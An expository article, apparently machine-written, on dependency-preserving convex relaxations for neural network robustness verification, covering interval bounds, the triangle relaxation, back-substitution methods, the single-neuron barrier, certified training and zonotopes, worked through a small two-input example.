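# Dependency-preserving convex relaxations in neural network verification

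## The verification problem and how interval bounds lose dependencies

Neural network verification is the task of proving mathematically that a trained network meets a requirement on every input in a given set. The most studied requirement is robustness. Image classifiers are prone to adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ from a correctly classified picture by a change too small for a person to notice but receive a different label. A robustness verifier is a program that tries to prove that no such input exists near a given picture. Robustness is appealing partly because "small changes do not alter the label" can be stated mathematically. By contrast, Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that formally stating which pictures show a dog is extremely hard, and that anyone who managed it would probably not need the network.

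Verifiers that work at scale use a simpler set that contains all of the network's possible behaviors, and usually many impossible ones. Much of this excess comes from treating quantities as independent when the network computes them from the same input. A dependency-preserving relaxation keeps some of the relations between these quantities, which are called dependencies.

### The problem and its vocabulary

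A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate. This function is very often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). The value of a neuron before the ReLU is its pre-activation. The last layer usually has no nonlinear function. In a classifier, it outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score.

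A verification problem consists of a network f, an input set X and a property. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) uses properties that are linear in the output: c·f(x) + d ≤ 0 for every x in X. Robustness requires one such property for each wrong class, stating that its logit minus the logit of the right class is at most zero. A ten-class problem therefore needs nine proofs. Each proof involves finding the maximum of c·f(x) + d over X, or an upper bound on it, and checking that the result is at most zero.

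X is normally a ball around a test input x0. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, each coordinate can change by up to ε independently of the others. In the ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of the change is at most ε, so if one pixel changes by ε, the others cannot change at all. The difference is large in high dimension. With n coordinates, a corner of the ℓ∞ ball is √n times ε from the centre, which is 28 times ε for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. A verifier that encloses an ℓ2 ball in a box therefore loses the dependency between coordinates before the first layer.

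A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true one. An adversarial attack, which follows gradients to search for a counterexample, can disprove robustness but cannot prove it. Gowal and colleagues show a digit that a network labels "eight". A standard attack, run for 200 steps from 10 random starting points, found no perturbation that changed the label, but exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same size that the network labels "two". Researchers usually measure a verifier's success by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. This score therefore depends on both the network and the verifier.

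### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each input determines which neurons have a positive pre-activation, which the ReLU passes on, and which neurons output zero. The network is a linear function on the inputs that share the same pattern, so checking the property on them is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. The difficulty is that a network with k neurons can have up to 2^k patterns.

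Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, use this to prove that deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP, the class of problems where a yes answer is quick to check given the right hint. Their hint is the pattern of active and inactive neurons. An earlier proof by Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the hint but did not show that its coordinates always fit in a reasonable number of digits.

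That the problem is also as hard as anything in NP follows from an encoding of 3-SAT, the question whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of three-part clauses. Sälzer and Lange need only one hidden layer:

- Each variable becomes an input xi in [0, 1]. Two ReLUs compute ReLU(1/2 − xi) + ReLU(xi − 1/2), the distance of xi from 1/2. It reaches its maximum of 1/2 only at 0 and at 1.
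- Each clause becomes one ReLU that acts as a penalty. "A or B or not C" turns into ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which on inputs of 0 and 1 is zero if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.
- The output is the sum of the distances minus the sum of the penalties.

The output never exceeds n/2, and it equals n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. So a program that could always decide quickly whether such a network's output stays below n/2 could also decide 3-SAT quickly, which few researchers expect to be possible.

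Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is the search for a counterexample. Proving that none exists is coNP-complete, as *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows for several formal versions of robustness. Obvious restrictions on the network or input set do not help much. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking an output threshold stays coNP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, over any input set that contains an open set, so shrinking the ball does not remove the worst-case hardness. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) find NP-completeness even in deep networks with a single input in [0, 1] and four neurons per layer, though the problem is easy with one neuron per layer. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that, for width-4 networks applied repeatedly, it is NP-hard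 even to approximate the worst-case output within a fixed error below 1/4.

These are worst cases, and trained networks are often easier to verify, but exact verification can still be slow. The exact solver in *Reluplex* (2017) handled networks ten times larger than its predecessors could. Yet it can need several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation of one input to a network of 300 neurons, according to Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. Complete verifiers based on branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases, need good relaxations to keep the number of cases down.

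### What a relaxation proves, and what a failed proof means

A convex relaxation replaces the set of value combinations that the network can take with a convex set that contains it. Maximising a linear function over a convex set is tractable if the set has a manageable description. Since the convex set includes every combination the network can take, the maximum over it is at least the true maximum. If this maximum is within the threshold, the property holds, so the method is sound. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the maximum may lie at a combination that no input produces.

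Convexity alone does not lose precision here, because a linear function has the same maximum on a set as on its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it. The hull of all the value combinations the network can actually produce would therefore give the exact answer. Nobody can compute with that hull efficiently, since doing so would solve the hard problem above. Verifiers instead relax the network in pieces, for instance with the triangle relaxation, which is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU given only an interval for its pre-activation. Relaxing the pieces separately and then combining the results loses precision.

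A failed proof therefore does not show whether the network is fragile or the bound is loose. Salman and colleagues measured the size of this uncertain region on a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained to resist attacks on MNIST (images of handwritten digits). They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1. Under attack, the network still classified 84.14% of the test images correctly, but the best possible relaxation that treats each neuron separately certified only 38.41%. Nearly half the images had neither a counterexample nor a proof. An exact solver with an hour per problem raised the certified share to 65.63%, so for at least 27 in every 100 images, the network was robust but the relaxation was too loose to prove it. A user could not have identified these images from the relaxation's output alone.

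### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

The simplest relaxation is a box, which bounds each quantity by an interval and records no relations between quantities. Interval arithmetic, which goes back to Ramon Moore's work in the 1960s, computes with these intervals. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and their difference is [a − d, b − c]. Each rule is exact when the two operands vary independently.

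If x ranges over [−1, 1], the subtraction rule bounds x − x by [−1 − 1, 1 − (−1)] = [−2, 2], although x − x is 0 for every x. The upper bound of 2 would require the first x to be 1 and the second to be −1 at the same time. This is called the dependency problem, and it can arise whenever a variable enters a calculation more than once. In a neural network, every input does so through many neurons.

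Interval bound propagation applies the same arithmetic to a network, layer by layer. The following network is small enough to do by hand. It has two inputs x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1], and

z1 = x1 + x2,  z2 = x1 − x2,  f = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2).

The property to prove is that f is below 2.5, which holds because the maximum of f is 2. When both pre-activations are positive, f = z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. When only one is positive, f equals that pre-activation, which is also at most 2.

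Interval bound propagation, in the form Gowal and colleagues give, proceeds as follows:

1. Write the input box as a centre μ and a radius r. Here μ = (0, 0) and r = (1, 1).
2. For a linear layer, the new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The rows of W are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The new centre is (0, 0) and the new radius (2, 2), so z1 and z2 each lie in [−2, 2].
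3. For an increasing function such as the ReLU, apply it to both ends of each interval. Both neurons now lie in [0, 2].
4. Treat the output layer like any other linear layer. The sum lies in [0, 4].

The bound is 4, which is not below 2.5, so the proof fails. Each interval in steps 2 and 3 is tight on its own, since z1 reaches 2 at x1 = x2 = 1 and z2 reaches 2 at x1 = 1, x2 = −1. But the bound of 4 is reached only if z1 and z2 both equal 2 at once, which would require x1 = 2, outside the input range. The error comes from taking absolute values in step 2, which turns the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) into the same row and discards the information that raising x2 raises z1 and lowers z2.

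The reachable pairs (z1, z2) form the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. The intervals describe the square around it, which has twice the area.

```
 z2
  2  +---------*---------+  (2, 2): f = 4, but no input gives this
     |       /   \       |
     |     /       \     |
     |   /           \   |
     | /               \ |
  0  *                   *
     | \               / |
     |   \           /   |
     |     \       /     |
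     |       \   /       |
 -2  +---------*---------+
    -2         0         2   z1
```

The points of the square that violate the property form a small triangle in the upper right corner, where z1 + z2 ≥ 2.5, and this triangle lies entirely outside the diamond.

Gowal and colleagues reduce the loss at the end of the network by merging the last linear layer with the property and bounding the difference between logits directly, rather than bounding each logit and then subtracting. If two logits depend on a hidden neuron with the same weight, the neuron cancels, whereas separate intervals would count its full range twice, as with x − x. This works only for the last layer because the ReLUs prevent earlier layers from being merged in the same way.

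In other cases, the losses compound. Suppose a further linear layer computes (z1 + z2)/2 and (z1 − z2)/2. These outputs equal x1 and x2, so each has range [−1, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2]. Each such pair of layers doubles the width, so after ten pairs, or twenty linear layers, the interval is 1,024 times too wide.

The effect also occurs in trained networks. In *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, Szász and Bánhelyi (2024) compared plain intervals with a method that represents each neuron as a linear expression in shared variables, using input intervals 0.02 wide. For a network with 3 layers of 50 neurons, the average output width was 4.70 with plain intervals and 0.62 with linear expressions. The widths were 35.15 and 0.08 for 6 layers of 500 neurons, and 1,088.51 and 1.20 for 4 layers of 1,024 neurons. The linear expressions took longer to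 compute, but on the smallest network the difference was only 0.0038 seconds versus 0.0006. Output width does not measure certified accuracy, but an output interval a thousand units wide is unlikely to certify any useful property.

Intervals are useful for training. Computing them takes about as much work as two ordinary evaluations of the network, so Gowal and colleagues could do it at every training step and penalise networks whose interval bounds were bad. Interval bounds work well on the resulting networks. On MNIST with pixel changes of up to 0.3, intervals alone gave a certified accuracy of 91.79%, and a near-exact solver only raised it to 91.95%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with changes of up to 2/255, the two figures were 44.12% and 50.02%. However, training this way can greatly reduce accuracy on unperturbed images. On a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection,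 the network classified 16% of them correctly, against 51% for ordinary training. Tighter relaxations matter most for networks that were not trained to suit the verifier.

The example loses the dependency between neurons of the same layer. A relaxation can also lose the dependency between a neuron and its inputs, if it bounds the ReLU's output from the pre-activation alone and ignores which inputs produced it. Another kind of dependency arises in products, where both factors may come from the same input. For x in [−1, 1], intervals put x·x in [−1, 1], although x·x is never negative. Such products are common in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, whose attention layers multiply vectors computed from the same text to obtain scores, turn the scores into weights and take weighted averages. The attention weights always sum to 1, but separate intervals for them admit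 combinations that sum to more or less. An attention layer also runs several such computations, called heads, side by side on the same input, and within a head every coordinate of the average uses the same weights. Bounding heads and coordinates one at a time allows a different worst-case input for each, just as the square does for z1 and z2.

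## Relaxing one neuron at a time

Interval arithmetic replaces every quantity in a network with a range, even when a linear layer determines it exactly. But a linear equation such as z1 = x1 + x2 already describes a convex set, so a verifier can keep it unchanged and relax only the ReLUs. CROWN, DeepPoly and alpha-CROWN do this, relaxing each ReLU separately. On the example network, this lowers the upper bound on f from 4 to 3. That is still too high to prove that f stays below 2.5, and no method that relaxes each neuron separately can lower it further.

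### The triangle relaxation

Suppose a neuron computes y = ReLU(z) and the verifier already has bounds showing that z lies in [l, u]. If l is at least 0, then y = z, and if u is at most 0, then y = 0. Both equations are linear, so the verifier can represent such a neuron exactly. The relaxation loses precision at unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u.

Over [l, u], the graph of an unstable neuron consists of a flat segment from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a rising segment from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set containing both segments is the triangle with those three corners. For l = −2 and u = 2 it looks like this, with dots marking the upper side:

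```
  y
 2.0                          *
 1.5                    .  /
 1.0              .     /
 0.5        .        /
 0.0  *===========*
     z=-2        z=0         z=2
```

Each side gives one inequality:

- y ≥ 0, from the flat segment
- y ≥ z, from the rising segment
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), from the line through (l, 0) and (u, u)

The upper line rises from 0 at z = l to u at z = u, so its slope is u/(u − l). The ReLU never rises above this line between these points because a convex function lies on or below the straight line joining any two points of its graph.

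The triangle is thickest at z = 0. The true output there is 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to −ul/(u − l), which is 1 in the drawing. The triangle's area is −ul/2, so halving both l and u, the ends of the pre-activation interval, cuts the area to a quarter.

Salman and colleagues credit the triangle to Ehlers (2017) and extend the construction to other activation functions. The lower boundary is the greatest convex function that stays below the activation, and the upper boundary is the smallest concave function that stays above it. For tanh, which is S-shaped, each boundary is partly a straight line and partly the curve itself.

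A verifier can put the triangles, the equations of the linear layers and the limits on the input into one linear program, but it first needs an interval for each neuron's pre-activation to construct the triangles. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) describes a two-stage procedure. The verifier first works through the hidden layers in order, using the triangles of all earlier layers and solving two linear programs per neuron to find its largest and smallest possible pre-activations. It then solves one more program for each wrong class. Since a large network can have millions of neurons, most verifiers use faster methods.

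### Substituting lines back to the input

CROWN (Zhang et al., 2018) and DeepPoly (Singh et al., 2019) avoid the linear programs by keeping only one lower and one upper line per neuron. The two methods are mathematically identical (Baader, Müller et al., 2023, *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*), although DeepPoly also accounts for floating-point rounding errors. The upper line is the upper side of the triangle. The lower line gives the bound y ≥ λz for some slope λ between 0 and 1, because no single line can follow both lower sides.

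With one line on each side, a verifier can bound an output from above by substitution:

1. Write the output as a linear expression in the neurons of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron with a positive coefficient by its upper line, and each neuron with a negative coefficient by its lower line. The new expression is never smaller than the output.
3. Replace each pre-activation by its formula in terms of the previous layer's neurons, and collect the terms. Contributions with opposite signs cancel at this point.
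4. Repeat until only the inputs remain. The result has the form a·x + d and is an upper bound for every x in the input set.
5. Maximise a·x + d over the input set. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x0, the maximum is a·x0 + d plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a.

This procedure, called back-substitution or bound propagation, takes absolute values only once, at the input, whereas interval arithmetic takes them at every layer. The verifier also needs intervals for the hidden neurons, which it gets by running the same procedure from each hidden layer back to the input, so the running time grows with the square of the number of layers. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* that, under mild conditions, back-substitution gives the same bound as a linear programming solver applied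 to the same two lines per neuron, with far less computation.

In the example network, both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2], so the upper line of each neuron is 2(z + 2)/4 = (z + 2)/2. Both neurons enter f with coefficient 1, so both take their upper lines:

f ≤ (z1 + 2)/2 + (z2 + 2)/2 = (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The input x2 cancels out because raising it raises z1 and lowers z2 by the same amount. Interval arithmetic lost this relation. The true maximum is 2, so keeping the relation halves the error, but the property f < 2.5 remains unproved.

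### Choosing the lower slopes

The slope λ of the lower line affects the bound whenever a neuron enters with a negative coefficient. Early methods such as Fast-Lin and DeepZ gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one, making the region between them a parallelogram. CROWN and DeepPoly choose the slope for each neuron from its interval, usually to minimize the area between the two lines. This area is u(u − l)/2 with λ = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 with λ = 1, so they choose 0 if the interval extends further below zero than above it, and 1 if it extends further above.

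This choice is best for the neuron but not always for the network. The lower bound on f shows why. With lower slopes α1 and α2,

f ≥ α1·z1 + α2·z2 = (α1 + α2)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2,

and the minimum of the right-hand side over the input box is −2 times the larger slope. Both intervals are symmetric, so slopes of 0 and 1 give regions of the same size and the area rule has no preference. Yet two slopes of 1 give a lower bound of −2, while two slopes of 0 give a lower bound of 0, which is exact.

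Alpha-CROWN tunes the slopes of the lower lines by gradient descent on the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the verifier can stop after any number of steps and the result is still sound. The triangle's two lower sides are together equivalent to requiring y ≥ αz for every α in [0, 1], so searching over α recovers information lost by fixing the slope. According to Kern and colleagues, leading verifiers still rely heavily on this kind of optimisation.

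Optimising the slopes cannot improve the upper bound of 3, because that calculation uses only upper lines. The linear program with complete triangles cannot improve it either. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both pre-activations equal 1, and both triangles allow an output of 1.5. These values satisfy every constraint, and the two outputs add up to 3.

Valid slopes are easy to determine for the ReLU but harder for newer activation functions such as GELU, which the language models GPT and BERT use, or Swish, which LLaMA uses. Kern and colleagues first fix a slope m, then shift the line up until it lies above the activation function g everywhere on the interval. The required offset is the maximum of g(z) − m·z over [l, u], and the corresponding minimum gives the lower line. For functions such as tanh, a formula gives the few points where this maximum can occur. For others, the method encloses the function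 between two piecewise linear ones before the optimisation starts, so it does not have to re-establish soundness at every gradient step. In their own experiments, the method proved up to 7.8 times as many properties as competing verifiers.

### What the method keeps and what it drops

Back-substitution keeps each neuron's linear dependence on everything before it but drops the joint behaviour of neurons within a layer. Roth attributes this loss to considering a separate worst-case perturbation for each neuron.

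In the example, the bound of 3 requires both neurons to have pre-activation 1 and output 1.5. For a single neuron, this pair is an average of two real cases, (z, y) = (2, 2) with weight 3/4 and (−2, 0) with weight 1/4, and no other weighting of real cases produces it. For both neurons together, an average over real inputs would therefore have to give weight 3/4 to z1 = 2 and weight 3/4 to z2 = 2, which puts weight at least 1/2 on inputs where both equal 2. The diamond of reachable values shows that no such input exists. The relaxation therefore allows a combination that no average of real inputs can produce, even though each triangle is as tight as possible for its own neuron.

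Salman and colleagues name two further sources of error, both of which grow with the size of the network. Each unstable neuron adds some slack. The verifier also computes intervals layer by layer, so wide intervals in early layers produce large triangles, which widen the intervals of the next layer.

### The single-neuron barrier

A natural response is to search for a better way of relaxing each neuron, or a cleverer way of solving the relaxed problem. Salman and colleagues proved that there is a limit to what either can achieve. Their theorem concerns a feed-forward network with a convex input set and a known interval for every pre-activation. It makes these assumptions about the verifier and the network:

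- The verifier keeps the linear layers exactly.
- It replaces each activation function by the condition lower(z) ≤ y ≤ upper(z), where the lower function is convex, the upper one is concave, and both are valid on the whole interval.
- Within a nonlinear layer, no two outputs depend on the same pre-activation. Every function that acts on neurons individually satisfies this, and so does max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image) if the patches do not overlap.

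The tightest such relaxation uses the convex hull of each activation function, which for ReLUs is the triangle. Any other choice gives a larger set, so it cannot give a better bound.

A verifier can also compute a bound without relaxing the ReLUs, by replacing the network's equations as hard constraints with weighted penalties for violating them. Any choice of weights gives a valid bound, and the Lagrangian dual problem is to find the weights that give the best one. Dvijotham and colleagues applied this idea in 2018 to the original problem, with its exact ReLUs. Salman and colleagues proved that the best bound from this dual is equal to the triangle's, even though nothing in the original problem has been relaxed. Their proof covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, max pooling over separate patches and several other functions. They also proved that taking the dual of an already relaxed problem does not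 change its optimal value, provided that the bounding functions have limited steepness.

Moving the equations into the objective with Lagrange multipliers splits the optimisation into a separate problem for each neuron. Each problem optimises a linear function over the graph of the neuron's ReLU. Because the function is linear, replacing the graph with its convex hull, the triangle, does not change the optimum. The dual method therefore optimises over the triangle without constructing it.

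The barrier applies only to convex relaxations that treat each nonlinear step by itself. "Optimal" describes the relaxation of each step, not the set of values that the whole network can take. Salman and colleagues list several methods outside their framework, including semidefinite relaxations, relaxations of a ReLU together with the linear layer before it, and verifiers that split unstable neurons into cases. The theorem also holds only for given pre-activation intervals, so a verifier with tighter intervals from another source can get a better bound.

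### How much the barrier costs in practice

A theoretical limit might not matter if existing methods are far from it, or if it is close to the exact answer. Salman and colleagues tested both possibilities in 2019 by computing the limit. They solved linear programs for every hidden neuron to get the tightest intervals the triangle relaxation allows, then solved the final programs exactly. This took about 100 million solver jobs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and more than 22 years of processor time. They estimated that one network of 10,000 neurons would need about eleven days of computation for ten images.

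The table below gives their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, converted from error rates to shares of test images. "Fast bound" is an algorithm by Wong and Kolter in the same family as CROWN. "Exact solver" gives the share that a mixed-integer programming solver could prove within an hour per problem. The three training methods are ordinary training, adversarial training on examples that an attack generates, and training that minimises Wong and Kolter's bound.

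| Training | ε | Fast bound | Best per-neuron relaxation | Exact solver | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 64.89% | 73.59% | 86.52% | 89.94% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% | 79.63% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.61% | 2.05% | 5.96% | 46.63% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 84.14% |
| On the bound | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 86.61% |
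| On the bound | 0.3 | 33.15% | 39.83% | 40.15% | 42.71% |

For the adversarially trained network, the fast bound and the attack are 55 percentage points apart, and the best possible per-neuron relaxation closes fewer than 10 of those points. The exact solver ran out of time on many images, so its figures for the first two training methods are lower limits. A faster solver could raise them, but not the figures for the per-neuron relaxation, which are already optimal.

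The three rows for ordinary training all describe one network. As ε increases from 0.02 to 0.05, the share of images that survive the attack roughly halves, while the share that the relaxation certifies drops from 73.59% to 2.05%. This drop is expected with the triangle relaxation, because a larger input ball widens the intervals, which enlarges the triangles and makes more neurons unstable. At ε = 0.05 even the exact solver resolved few cases, so it is unclear from these results how much of the remaining gap is due to looseness in the relaxation and how much to adversarial examples that the attack missed.

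A second experiment, on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, included convolutional networks and networks with up to nine hidden layers. It compared the largest radius each method could certify with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. On MNIST, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified one.

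Depth seems to make the problem worse. Among adversarially trained MNIST networks with 100 neurons per layer, the network with two hidden layers had an average certified radius of 0.044 and an average attack radius of 0.081. With nine layers, the certified radius fell to 0.025 and the attack radius rose to 0.095, so the deeper network was, if anything, harder to attack. The sample was only ten images, but the result is consistent with the explanation that errors accumulate from one layer's intervals to the next.

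### Functions that per-neuron relaxations cannot bound exactly

The barrier applies to a given network, but many networks compute the same function, and some are easier to bound than others. For instance, ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) are equal, but for x in [−1, 1] interval arithmetic gives the exact range [0, 1] for the first and [−1, 2] for the second. So perhaps one could always find a network that computes the same function and for which per-neuron relaxation is exact.

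Baader and colleagues studied this for continuous piecewise linear functions, which include every ReLU network. They call the analysis of a network precise if the relaxation returns the network's exact minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. For each type of relaxation, they asked which functions can be computed by a finite ReLU network whose analysis is precise.

With a single input, the triangle can handle more functions than intervals can. Intervals can handle every function that only rises or only falls, but not every convex function. For example, Mirman and colleagues showed that no ReLU network can compute |x| in a form that intervals bound exactly. The standard network for |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On [−1, 1], each term lies in [0, 1], so intervals give an upper bound of 2 instead of 1. The upper lines of the two triangles, (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2, sum to exactly 1 because x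 cancels. Baader and colleagues proved that the triangle can handle every convex function of one input, and that CROWN-style lines can too if the lower slope is always 0 or always 1.

The tighter relaxation also allows more ways to build the network. The construction uses one ReLU for each bend in the function, and each ReLU can open to the left or to the right. The triangle relaxation is precise for every combination of directions, so a function with ten bends has 2^10 = 1,024 suitable networks of this kind, compared with only one when the lower slope is fixed at 0.

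With two inputs, even the triangle fails, and it fails on a very simple function, max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). On the box where x and y both lie in [0, 1], the difference x − y lies in [−1, 1], so the triangle's upper line gives

max(x, y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2.

At x = y = 1 this bound equals 1.5, whereas the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no other finite ReLU network solves the problem, whatever its depth, width or connections between distant layers. The proof runs as follows:

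1. A finite ReLU network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear. So there is a point on the diagonal x = y with a small neighbourhood in which every ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal.
2. In this neighbourhood, each ReLU that switches depends only on the sign of x − y. Sums of such ReLUs, and ReLUs applied to such sums, collapse step by step into a linear function plus a single multiple of ReLU(x − y). The collapsed network has a triangle analysis at least as tight as the original's.
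3. For the collapsed network to compute the maximum, it must be y + ReLU(x − y).
4. After rescaling the neighbourhood, the calculation above applies, and the bound is too high by half the width of the box.

The function max(x, y) never decreases when x or y increases, so its largest value on a box is at the top corner. Yet the most precise per-neuron relaxation cannot compute that value exactly for any ReLU network that encodes the function. Per-neuron relaxation therefore cannot be exact for the whole class of nondecreasing convex functions of several inputs. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *On the Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations* that relaxing neurons jointly can avoid this failure for the maximum of any number of inputs.

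How much this matters depends on whether one needs exact bounds. An earlier theorem by Baader and colleagues states that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function so that even its interval bounds are correct to within that tolerance. The impossibility result doesn't contradict this theorem, but such a network may be impractically large, and training may not produce it. The impossibility result also applies only to networks that build the maximum out of ReLUs. If max pooling is a single operation with its own convex hull, as in Salman and colleagues' framework, the upper bound on this box is 1.

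### Training networks to suit the relaxation

Certified training makes a loose relaxation good enough by changing the network instead of tightening the relaxation. At each step, the training program computes an upper bound on the loss that any allowed perturbation could cause, and adjusts the weights to reduce that bound. The bound can fall because the network becomes more robust or because it becomes easier to analyse.

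Linear layers show what makes a network easier to analyse with interval bounds. If two consecutive linear layers have weight matrices W1 and W2, perturbing the inputs by up to r changes the outputs by at most |W2·W1|r, but interval arithmetic gives a bound of |W2|·|W1|r. The two bounds agree if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. In the example network, x2 reaches f along one path with weight 1 and another with weight −1. When both ReLUs are active, the two effects cancel, but interval arithmetic adds their magnitudes and gets 2.

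Training on interval bounds penalises such cancellations. Mao and colleagues cite a proof that intervals give good bounds only under a strong restriction on the signs of the weights. With ReLUs between the layers, the restriction matters for neurons that are active somewhere in the perturbation ball. The restriction favours networks whose output, within each ball, only rises or only falls with each pixel. Tighter relaxations can improve the bounds on such networks only slightly, because the triangle lies inside the box that interval arithmetic uses for the same neuron and is therefore nearly exact wherever the intervals are. In Gowal and colleagues' results on MNIST, for example, a near-exact solver added only 0.16 percentage points to what intervals certified.

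The table shows a similar effect for training on Wong and Kolter's bound. At ε = 0.1, the best per-neuron relaxation certified 82.76% of the images for the network trained this way, less than 3 points below the exact figure. After adversarial training, the shortfall was at least 27 points. Salman and colleagues concluded that the barrier need not prevent progress if the aim is to produce a certified network rather than to certify an existing one.

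Training on Wong and Kolter's bound lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. The network with ordinary training misclassified 2.05% of the clean test digits, while the networks trained on the bound misclassified 4.09% for ε = 0.1, 15.72% for ε = 0.2, 39.22% for ε = 0.3 and 67.97% for ε = 0.4. Some of this loss may be due to the networks' small size. But Gowal and colleagues' network also lost most of its accuracy on the reduced ImageNet collection with interval training.

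According to Baader and colleagues, by 2023 training with tighter relaxations had consistently worked worse than training with intervals, even though intervals constrain the network so severely, and all the leading methods of certified training built on interval bounds. They cite Jovanović and colleagues, who argued that a training bound needs more than tightness. It should also change continuously as the weights change, and it should not respond to small changes of the weights in a way that makes optimisation difficult. Among the relaxations they compared, only intervals met these two additional requirements.

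The area rule for lower slopes can make the bounds discontinuous in the network's parameters. In the example network, the intervals of both neurons are exactly symmetric, so slopes of 0 and 1 give the same area. A tiny negative bias on both neurons makes the rule select 0, which gives a lower bound on f of about 0, while a tiny positive bias makes it select 1, and the lower bound drops to about −2. Gradient descent can't account for such a jump because the gradient doesn't reflect it. Interval bounds are generally looser, but they change smoothly enough for gradient descent to optimize them.

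On this account, tighter relaxations fail in training because they are hard to optimise, and better optimisation methods could make them worthwhile. Baader and colleagues consider this plausible, since their results for functions of one input show that a tighter relaxation allows both more functions and more networks for each function. But their theorem on the maximum shows that even perfect training with the triangle relaxation could not produce a ReLU network that computes max(x, y) and has exact bounds on every box. They suggest that certified training may therefore need relaxations that treat several neurons together, or non-convex methods.

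## Zonotopes: tracking shared sources of variation

Back-substitution links neurons to the input by working backwards from every layer. With zonotopes, the verifier works forward from the input and passes through the network only once. It writes each neuron as a linear expression in a common set of variables, so neurons that depend on the same variable stay linked. On the example network, zonotopes bound f within [−1, 3], while the true range is [0, 2]. The upper bound is no better than CROWN's, but a verifier can tighten it by adding constraints, cases or products to the shared variables. It can also share the variables between two runs of a network.

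### Linear expressions in shared variables

A zonotope with centre c and matrix G is the set of all points c + Ge, where the entries of the vector e range independently over [−1, 1]. Each column of G, called a generator, gives the effect of one entry of e on all coordinates. A box is a zonotope in which each entry of e affects only one coordinate.

A linear layer turns c + Ge into (Wc + b) + (WG)e. This step is exact and keeps the same variables e. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) state in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that the new zonotope still matches the layer's outputs exactly when the values of some variables are fixed. The new zonotope therefore records both the set of outputs and which inputs lead to which outputs.

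The verifier finds a coordinate's range by adding up the absolute values in its row of G and going that far from the centre in both directions. The expressions themselves keep their signs, so matching terms can cancel. If x = e1, then x − x = e1 − e1 = 0, where interval arithmetic gave [−2, 2]. The terms cancel only if both use the same variable. Writing the second x as e2 would describe the same interval, but the difference would again range over [−2, 2]. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) therefore gives every variable a unique identifier. When a network controls a machine, these identifiers preserve the linear relations between the machine's state and the network's commands.

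In the example network, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2. These expressions describe exactly the diamond of reachable pairs, not the square around it.

### The ReLU step

Stable neurons need no relaxation. For an unstable neuron with z in [l, u], the verifier replaces the ReLU by a line of slope λ and encloses the error, ReLU(z) − λz. This error is −λl at z = l, 0 at z = 0 and (1 − λ)u at z = u, with straight lines in between. It therefore lies between 0 and the larger of the two end values. The band is narrowest when the end values are equal, which happens at λ = u/(u − l). Both are then −ul/(u − l). With μ equal to half of this,

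y = λz + μ + μ·e_new,

where e_new is a new variable in [−1, 1]. The result is DeepZ's parallelogram. Its upper and lower sides must be parallel because one new variable with a fixed coefficient can only produce a band of constant width.

Both neurons in the example have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/2:

- y1 = (e1 + e2)/2 + 1/2 + e3/2
- y2 = (e1 − e2)/2 + 1/2 + e4/2
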